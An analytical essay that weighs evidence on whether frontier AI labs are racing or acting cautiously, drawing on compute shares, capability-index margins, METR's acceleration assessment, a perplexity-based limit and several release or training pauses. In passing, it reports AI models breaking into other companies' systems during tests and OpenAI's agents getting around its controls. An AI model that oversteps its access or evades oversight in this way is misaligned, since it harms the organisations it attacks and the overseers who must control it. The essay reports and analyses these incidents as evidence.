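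A racing lab would still fund a good deal of safety work, because much of it improves the product. The institute's survey lists reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of a model's answers) as an example of product safety. This training makes a model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes a chatbot pleasant and useful enough to sell, so a lab could count much of its ordinary product training as safety work. Filters and monitoring also have commercial value.

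The most informative measure would count as safety work only what a purely commercial lab would not pay for. It would include research on systems that do not exist yet and studies of models deliberately trained to misbehave. It could also include tests that a lab builds and gives to its competitors. A racing lab can cut this work without losing customers. OpenAI's superalignment team did this kind of work, so the company's refusal to give the team compute is more telling than the size of the company's budget for filters.

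The absolute amount of compute and staff is the better measure for judging whether a lab's place at the frontier produces useful safety research, while the share is better evidence of what the lab is willing to give up. A lab with 100 units of compute that gives 2% to alignment does twice as much alignment research as a lab with 5 units that gives 20%. Judged by share alone, a large lab can therefore look careless beside a small one that achieves much less.

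A falling share does not always mean that a lab has become less cautious. Some safety work has a roughly fixed size. A lab that has built a good set of biology tests does not need 2.5 times as many the next year. Alignment experiments are different if Anthropic is right that researchers must keep studying safety methods on larger models, because each round then takes more compute. A lab that gives this as its reason for building frontier models should expect its alignment compute to grow roughly as fast as its training compute. If alignment compute stays flat while the models grow, the lab is not doing the research that was supposed to justify building them.

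OpenAI moved compute to safety after a public failure, when a racing lab would have had nearly as much reason to do so as a cautious one. Newsroom America relays a New York Times report that employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its models during training. If so, the transfer corrected a shortage the company already had reason to know about. The transfer is evidence that OpenAI learned from the incident, but also that it had previously put too little into monitoring. On balance, it should hardly change a reader's estimate of whether OpenAI is racing.

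ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, no specific incident had led to its November decision. A decision made without an emergency is better evidence of caution than one made in response to an emergency, though public pressure on the whole industry had been growing for months.

A transfer is also easy to reverse. Companies announce when they move people to safety work, but they have little reason to announce when the same people go back. To find out whether a transfer has lasted, an outsider would need the lab's figures from before it, just after it and a year later, all using the same definitions. The most useful year would be one in which a rival took the lead, because a racing lab could most easily get extra chips by taking them from alignment research. If a lab fell behind and still let its alignment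 compute grow as fast as its total compute, that might multiply the odds that it is cautious by three or four.

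## How large are the capability steps, in public and inside the lab?

A lab that doesn't assign chips and staff to safety work should be able to improve its models faster, and outsiders can look for signs of this in the models it releases. A capability step is the difference in measured capability between a new model and the best earlier one. Outsiders can compare a release with the best earlier model from any lab to see how far it moves the public frontier, or with the same lab's best earlier model to see how much that lab has improved. The two measurements can differ greatly, because a lab that has fallen behind can improve a lot without passing any other lab.

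The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows both comparisons. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its overall ability. It sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. At that rate, a one-point gain takes a little under four weeks.

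### Who set the records

In Epoch's table of scores to August 2026, the first record holder is GPT-4, with 126.2 points, and the last is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 162.5. Seventeen launches after GPT-4 set a new record. OpenAI's 12 added 29.3 of the 36.3 points gained since GPT-4, Google's two added 4.7, and Anthropic's three added 2.3. Eight of OpenAI's 12 broke a record already held by an OpenAI model.

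The median margin over the previous best model was about two points, or seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. Only two margins were much larger. OpenAI's o1-mini beat the previous best model by 6.6 points in September 2024 (o1-preview, launched the same day, beat it by 5.8), and o1 added another 6.0 in December. Models that do not reason have improved by only about 6 points a year, so o1-mini's margin equaled more than a year of their progress.

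The table compares some of these launches with two that set no record.

| Model | Compared with the best earlier model from any lab | Compared with the lab's own best earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | +0.3 | +5.4 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | +6.6 | +7.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | +2.8 | +7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | +2.0 | +4.8 |
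| Muse Spark (April 2026) | −6.0 | +19.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | +3.2 | +3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | +0.8 | +4.8 |

Meta's Muse Spark was by far the largest step over its own lab's earlier work, but it still scored six points below the leader. A large step is weak evidence of racing, because the lab may simply have been doing badly or have released nothing for a year. The first column is more relevant to the pace of the industry, but its numbers are less reliable.

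Many of the margins are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude 3 Opus runs from 122.1 to 128.9, and the interval for GPT-4 is even wider, so a lead of 0.3 is effectively a tie. Scores also shift when they are re-estimated between editions. Gemini 3 Pro has 153.1 points in this table and 154.0 in Epoch AI's separate analysis of the speed of progress, a difference larger than four of the 17 record margins. Claude Fable 5 is ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in this edition but slightly behind in another. It is therefore safer to take all the scores from one edition and treat any margin under a point as a tie.

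The choice of models matters even more for Fable 5, which put Anthropic ahead of its rivals in June 2026. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models, which use more computing power on each answer. If we treat these as settings rather than separate models and leave them out, the best earlier model is the ordinary GPT-5.5. Fable 5's margin then grows from 0.8 points to 3.8, which would make it the largest step since o1.

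### Small steps or second place?

Even if capabilities could be measured perfectly, people would disagree about how large a cautious lab's steps should be and how often it should take them. OpenAI favors iterative deployment, in which modest, frequent releases let people discover problems while they are still small. A lab that works in secret for three years and then releases everything at once gives people no chance to do this.

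Cybersecurity offers some support for giving people access in stages. Selected partners with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to find and fix flaws in their software. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Defenders presumably repaired many of these before attackers had a model as good. The case also shows a limit of the index, because a rise of a few points in general capability can include a very large jump in one dangerous ability.

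But the small steps of iterative deployment help only if people have time to adjust between them. A new record comes about every seven weeks, and a school or a parliament needs much longer than that to adjust. A racing lab would release often too, so releasing in small steps would be better evidence of caution if OpenAI named the adjustments it was waiting for and delayed a release until they had happened.

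The other view is that a cautious lab should stay slightly behind the leader, so it can study powerful models without giving its rivals a better model to catch up with. Many people thought Anthropic had promised to do this. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It also aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and had started to release Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. These were intentions about the pace of the field, and they included no rule against releasing the best model. The stronger claim, that Anthropic would release only "second-best" models, comes from accounts of what its leaders told investors and staff in private.

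Claude 3 Opus became the test case in 2024. Its lead over GPT-4 on the index was too small to measure reliably, so it hardly breaks even the stronger version of the promise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that June, had a somewhat clearer lead of 1.2 points. Anthropic presented both models as advances on the state of the art, which a company trying not to excite its rivals would have avoided.

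It is harder to tell whether Claude 3 made anyone else move faster. After Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead, OpenAI took the record back in 40 days with a new version of GPT-4 Turbo and raised it again with GPT-4o in May. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then set the fourth record in 16 weeks. Epoch AI also dates the general speed-up in the best score to April 2024. But OpenAI can't have built GPT-4o from scratch in the roughly ten weeks after Claude 3's release, and Epoch links the speed-up to reasoning models and more work on reinforcement learning. Claude 3 may have brought some launch dates forward, but there is little reason to think it changed how fast the technology improved.

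Between September 2024 and June 2026, Anthropic then stayed just behind the leader, as its early supporters had expected. It set no record in this edition of the index, and its strongest new models trailed by 0.1 to 4 points. This is evidence of caution only if Anthropic could have taken the lead. A lab trying as hard as it could with fewer chips would have produced the same scores, and Anthropic did not claim to be holding these models back.

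A follower may still push the pace. If leaders cut their precautions as their lead shrinks, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a follower that stays one point behind puts the leader under almost as much pressure as an equal would. To relieve that pressure, the follower would have to fall well back, and it would then lose much of its reason for being near the frontier.

### Models the public cannot use

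Both patterns depend on the best public model being close to the best model in existence. If a lab keeps a much stronger model for internal use, society is adjusting to older technology, and a lab that seems to be behind may be ahead.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of what one company has beyond its public models. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing part of the research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR used benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, employee surveys and about 15 interviews.

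METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark part of this estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, so its points are not interchangeable with Epoch's. On that scale, growth was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

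The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts from METR itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look higher by comparison. METR gave almost no weight to informal polls in which employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Employees had answered quickly, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for experiments to finish.

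METR's data included three recent models that Anthropic had not released, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi explains that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in speed. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at about 1.7 in its document for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small public model. Including the recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation much less plausible.

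The dates also allow a rough estimate of how far ahead internal models might be. If a lab's best internal model is three months ahead of its public one, the gap is about 3.5 points at the industry's usual pace, or 7 points if the lab is improving twice as fast. Even 3.5 points is larger than any record margin since o1. This estimate uses Epoch's scale and assumes steady progress, so it only shows the likely order of magnitude.

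A lab can therefore look slow in public while moving fast inside. Suppose its internal models improve by 24 points a year, but every three months it releases a model only 3 points better than the last. Outsiders would see 12 points of progress a year, slightly less than the industry's recent average. After one year, the lab's best model would be 12 points ahead of anything its customers could use. This gap need not involve deception, since the largest model may cost too much to serve to millions of people, and the lab may not want competitors to study its answers.

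Caution produces a gap too. A lab that tests for longer keeps each finished model inside for longer, and a lab that finds a model too dangerous may never release it. METR's data also included an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022, perhaps the early Claude that the company had withheld. The size of the gap therefore doesn't distinguish a racing lab from a cautious one, and how the lab uses the model before release is a more useful indicator. The delay gives the lab little advantage over rivals if only its safety team can use the model, but if hundreds of researchers use it to build the next one, the lab keeps most of the competitive benefit while looking restrained to the public. Anthropic's researchers use their internal models this way, mostly as assistants, and the company's promised 14-day wait before such use would shorten the head start only slightly.

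A model in heavy internal use can do harm before its public launch. Pre-launch safety tests therefore suit it less well than they suit products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", and that labs often had not switched on their safeguards. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their models were running without the usual protections when they broke into other companies' systems during tests. A wide capability gap between internal and public models is more worrying at a lab that works like this than at one that protects both equally carefully.

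### How much Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic invited METR in, gave it sensitive data and allowed it to publish an unflattering conclusion. The report came out shortly before the company's share offering, and less than two months after its chief executive had called for a slower pace. A lab that cared only about winning would have had good reason to refuse such a review. But Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other labs how to go faster. Both reasons are probably true, but either a racing lab or a cautious one could honestly give them.

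METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

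The public sentence was not false, because it was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate. But it left out what a worried reader most needed to know, that the estimate was close to the threshold and might be over it. A commercial lab would have been somewhat more likely to write it that way, but a cautious lab would have been somewhat more likely to let METR find and publish the difference, so together these facts leave the odds about the same. The acceleration is also weak evidence of racing, because any lab whose researchers get better tools will speed up unless it decides not to.

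### A limit that several labs could share

METR's assessment took 11 weeks and covered one company. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Every lab could apply this measure to a model as soon as pretraining ends, or even earlier.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over a long text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to that average. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI takes its measurements on a fixed sample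 of company code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

The table gives the levels described in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The two middle columns convert these levels using natural logarithms, as researchers normally do.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
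|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 2.0 | 50% | Not known in advance |

Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki expects more to appear between 0.7 and 0.68, but he admits that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is the main argument for a limit based on a general measure, because a rule that applies only after a test detects a dangerous ability offers no protection against one that nobody has thought to test for.

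He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor their models better. One possible condition for crossing it is a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as noting that the proposal does not define the condition, explain how to measure it or name anyone to verify it.

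A common numerical limit would still improve on the present rules. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the labs' own capability thresholds differ so much that outsiders have trouble comparing them or checking whether a model has crossed one. With a common limit, an evaluator could state, without relying on release dates, how far a lab's best internal model was ahead of its public one, how large each new pretraining step was, and which lab had exceeded the limit.

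But perplexity measures only pretraining. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher. Most of that progress came from later training and from reasoning, and a limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of it. A lab could evade the limit by stopping pretraining just short of 0.7 and using its spare chips for reinforcement learning. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover the resulting gains.

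Comparing labs is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total log-loss of 200. If one lab's system cuts the page into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0, which would be an enormous difference on OpenAI's scale. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this. Choosing the test text is harder, because labs may train on a public text, while a secret one requires an outside body to keep it and run it on models that the labs would prefer not to share.

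OpenAI published its own scores along with the proposal, even though they help competitors see where it stands. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said this was more than Anthropic had disclosed. An outside organisation examined the data behind Anthropic's figures, whereas readers have to take OpenAI's on trust. OpenAI's graph also shows a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and shows that OpenAI, too, has a stronger internal model, the next one after GPT-6.2.

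The disclosure is modest evidence of caution, since OpenAI gave up some secrecy and risked little else. The level of the first limit would tell us more. A limit that OpenAI's best internal model had already passed would mostly restrain its rivals, so a leading lab that was racing might well propose one. Accepting a limit that OpenAI would be the first to reach would be stronger evidence of caution, because OpenAI would have to stop and let the others catch up.

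## Has the lab ever declined to ship, and what did it cost?

Outsiders rarely know how strong a lab's unreleased models are, but labs sometimes announce that they are holding one back. This can be good evidence of caution, because the lab gives up sales and perhaps its lead. Press reports tend to call all such decisions "pauses", although there are five different kinds.

- A lab cancels a release when it never sells the model in the form it had planned.
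- It limits access when it gives the model only to chosen users.
- It delays a release when everyone gets the model later than planned.
- It pauses training when it stops a run or puts off the start of one.
- It restricts internal use when it keeps a model from some of its own staff, or from some kinds of work.

A lab that cancels, limits or delays a release loses income, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one. Pausing training or restricting internal use slows work on the next model. A racing lab would find this delay harder to accept, even though customers might not notice it for months.

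| Case | What the lab did | Incident or order beforehand | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenAI (February 2019) | Limited access | None | Full release in November 2019 |
| First Claude, Anthropic (spring 2022) | Delayed release | None | Claude went on sale in March 2023 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (February to June 2026) | Delayed release, then limited access | None reported | Public release in June |
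| Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (June 2026) | Suspended the model | Order from the US government | Fable 5.1 came out in September |
| OpenAI's training runs (August 2026) | Paused training | Hugging Face breach | Largest run went ahead from 28 August |
| Muse, Meta (by September 2026) | Delayed release | A Muse model had hacked a company during a test | Zuckerberg suggested that the industry need not slow down |
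| GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI (September 2026) | Cancelled release | OpenAI's agents had got around its controls | GPT-6.2 Astra came out by late November |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Google (September 2026) | Limited access | Google had disclosed three break-ins by Gemini | Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models by 18 November |
| Anthropic's newest models (November 2026) | Paused training and releases, restricted internal use | None, according to Amodei | Pretraining due to start in January |

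### Refusals before anything had gone wrong

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, in February 2019 but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outside researchers had already published a copy of similar size in August. OpenAI did not sell models at the time, so the wait cost it almost no income, and the case is weak evidence of what it would do with a profitable product. Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, as Tech Trenches points out, so he had seen a staged release before he founded Anthropic.

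Anthropic lost far more by keeping the first Claude for safety research in 2022 instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and quickly became the best-known company in the field. But a refusal to ship is strong evidence of a lab's motives only if the lab *expected* to lose a lot. Anthropic probably expected to lose much less than it did, since hardly anyone knew in the spring of 2022 how popular chatbots would become.

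The value of a leading model was well known by 2026, which makes Claude Mythos Preview a better case. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February, but its safeguards against hacking were not ready. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to a few partners, who used it to test and strengthen their defences, and opened it to the public in June. Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who had listed nine signs that Anthropic simply wanted to win, including computing deals worth $500 billion and a team designing its own chips. Amodei also said in his defence that Anthropic had turned away companies under Chinese control, as Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*.

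Amodei estimated that the Mythos delay had lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is plausible because, at the industry's usual pace, four months of progress come to almost five points on Epoch's index, more than any record margin since o1. OpenAI's models held first place among public models for most of that time.

The delay may have been shorter than four months, though. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned the release for February. If it finished training only that month, this plan would have left little time for ordinary testing. Allowing a month for those tests reduces the extra wait to about three months. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, so limiting access also protected the public less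 than Anthropic intended.

Even so, Anthropic for months held back a product it could have sold, while its main competitor released better and better models. This might multiply the odds that Anthropic is cautious by three or four. The shift should be smaller for readers who suspect Anthropic lacked the chips to serve Mythos to everyone.

### Refusals after an incident or an order

In August, weeks after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment while it secured its research environments and expanded monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

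Two weeks of progress adds about half a point on Epoch's index, less than the error in most scores. OpenAI also moved many of the chips to other models and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Even a racing lab would have had to repair its research environments, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits or a government order. The August pause is therefore almost no evidence either way. Holding the largest run is slightly stronger evidence, because that run was OpenAI's route to a stronger model.

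Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had hacked three organisations, and then slowed some of its work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. A pause matters less if the lab doesn't use it to fix what went wrong.

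OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due for public release in October, looks much more costly at first. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

An earlier example treated shelving a finished, profitable model as very strong evidence, with invented odds of 10 to 1 in favour of caution. OpenAI's decision to hold back a model is weaker evidence. The company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and thezvi's *AI #196* notes that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by Thanksgiving, 26 November, so customers waited at most eight weeks for an upgrade. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a purely commercial lab might have held it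 back too. And OpenAI had just disclosed another escape by one of its models, so releasing a model with the same fault would have looked especially reckless.

In *AI #197*, thezvi judged the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. If safety changes were part of the reason Astra was less useful, OpenAI gave up more than a few weeks of sales. The cancellation perhaps doubles the odds that OpenAI was being cautious that autumn.

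Meta's case is harder to weigh. KTVU reports that a Muse model hacked another company in August during a security test, after a set-up mistake gave it internet access. In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was suggesting at the time that the whole industry did not need to slow down, so the delay also supported his argument. To judge what a lab lost through such a delay, an outsider needs the old and new launch dates and a reason to believe that the model would otherwise have been ready.

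On 18 September, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. KTVU reports that Google did so only after The Wall Street Journal inquired. Twelve days later, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and restricted access to it at first. A company may limit a launch as a precaution, but it may also do so because it has too few chips or wants to find faults before most customers arrive. The restriction did not delay the Gemini 4 family for long. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

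The US government ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so it should be counted separately from voluntary decisions not to ship. Anthropic lost sales, but any company would have obeyed, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The limited first release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI attributed to a government request, is similar. A lab's response to an order could still be informative if the lab did more than the order required, or if it fought an order that its own tests supported.

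### What Anthropic held back in November 2026

Press accounts of Amodei's essay of 30 November disagree about what Anthropic had stopped. ABC News reported a six-week delay in training. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the same six weeks as a pause in the release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported two separate measures.

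The essay shows that Anthropic had delayed both training and releases, but for different models. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that the company recently "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. The six weeks apply only to pretraining, and a model that hasn't begun pretraining can't be awaiting release.

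| What Anthropic held back | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Enough progress on security and alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | No date given | Better misuse classifiers |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Not stated | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls |
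| Use of new frontier models in capabilities research | 14 days after training, as a trial | The end of the 14 days |

It is unclear when the hold on releases began or which models it covers. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches, so the hold either began later or covers only stronger models. Some of the unreleased models that METR examined may be on hold. If the hold lasts, it could become the most informative of the four measures. Google released Neon on 18 November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra no more than about a week later, so Anthropic would be holding back finished models while its rivals launched theirs.

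Amodei says Anthropic delayed training to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company is setting up restricted computing clusters and revising its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data. According to Mathur, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Having just found so many weaknesses, the company has a real reason to wait before it creates a model that is more valuable to steal. Mathur also says that Anthropic now assesses whether major new training methods are safe and easy to monitor before it adopts them.

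Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and the delay is not a step towards one. He says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Johnson also took him to suggest that the company would not stand by while competitors passed it. If that is right, rivals limit how long Anthropic will delay, and a safety-motivated lab would sometimes have to wait longer. January will therefore be a better test than November. If Anthropic found its security inadequate and kept waiting while a rival pulled ahead, it would be doing something few racing labs would do.

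### How much is six weeks?

Amodei calls the delay substantial because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means two to four, six weeks is between a third and two-thirds of that gap. He estimates that Chinese models are usually six to twelve months behind, so the delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the American lead.

Epoch's figures give a similar result. The industry usually gains 1.6 points in six weeks, so a six-week delay would erase most of the median lead of about two points. A lab improving twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, would gain more than three points in that time.

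These comparisons assume that a late start delays the finished model by the same amount. Anthropic can probably recover some of the time, because its smaller experiments continue and may give the run better methods, and Anthropic may also have more chips by then. Suppose its compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the run would have taken 12 weeks if it had started on time. Six weeks later, Anthropic would have 11% more compute, so the run would take just under 11 weeks, recovering more than a week. But the delay could be longer than six weeks, since a move from early November to late January would be almost three months.

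Six weeks is also much shorter than the wait for Mythos, but the two delays differ in kind. With Mythos, Anthropic gave up sales of a finished model that its researchers could keep working with. The training delay postpones a model that even Anthropic doesn't have yet, and most of the cost of the delay will come in 2027.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod in a reactor, according to Freedom Bunker. The wait gives people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than their predecessors, and to let a qualified agency extend it.

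If a lab trains new models quickly enough, a 60-day wait stops its researchers from ever using the newest one for capabilities research. The three internal models in METR's report finished training roughly six weeks apart. Suppose a lab completes a better model every 42 days and would otherwise use each one immediately. With a 14-day wait, its researchers would use the previous model a third of the time and the newest the rest of the time. With a 60-day wait, the next model would arrive before the wait was over, so they would always be one or two models behind. With a 90-day wait, they would be two or three behind.

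The rule may delay capabilities research by less than 14 days. Mynavi News reports that safety and security staff may use the model during the wait once Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe for internal use. Anthropic would have to do those checks anyway, so if they took ten days, the rule would add only four. A lab could also get around such a rule by letting its researchers use a checkpoint from shortly before the end of training, unless the rule covered checkpoints too.

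Anthropic gives up so little in the trial that it should hardly change a reader's estimate of the company's motives. The trial may be more useful as a rehearsal, since Anthropic can find out which research the exemption for safety work covers in practice and how hard the wait is to enforce. A voluntary wait of 60 days would be far stronger evidence of caution, because rivals would not be waiting too.

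### Explanations other than caution

A lab may decline to release a model because it would cost too much to run. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, written in late 2024, discusses Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic had promised for that year and never released. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had finished the model and that it performed well. Instead of selling it, the company used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to score that model's answers. Anthropic was charging $75 per million output tokens for its largest model and $15 for Sonnet, so it had little reason to sell a large model once a small one could do nearly as much. From outside, this looked much like a safety decision, because only the lab could use the stronger model.

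Cost could explain part of the limited access to Mythos. It explains the November training delay less well, since Anthropic was continuing other research and had plenty of money after its share offering. But data centres take time to build, and if the new restricted clusters weren't ready in November, Anthropic would have had to wait or train the model on less secure machines. A racing lab would probably have used the less secure machines. To tell whether a chip shortage or caution caused the delay, an outsider would need to know whether the machines for the run were ready in November and, if so, what they were used for instead.

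Another common explanation is publicity. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors how powerful it is. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought instead that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. He also cited the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincerely worried but argued that the company benefits from the framing.

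Tech Trenches makes this case in the most detail, observing that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly appeared near product launches and financing events. But chance would produce much of that pattern. Anthropic launched models on nine days in the year to June 2026. The ten days before and after each launch, plus the launch days themselves, cover up to 189 days, about half the year. Almost any essay would therefore have a good chance of appearing near a launch, and counting financing events raises that chance further.

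A desire for publicity also explains announcements better than it explains long delays. A lab that wanted attention could call its model dangerous, hold it back for a week and then sell it. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for months, and Amodei described what this had cost only in October, after Calvin's criticism. The training delay first appeared among the risk factors in a filing for investors, which companies don't usually use for advertising. The later essay brought Anthropic a lot of attention, so a desire for publicity may explain when and how the company told the public.

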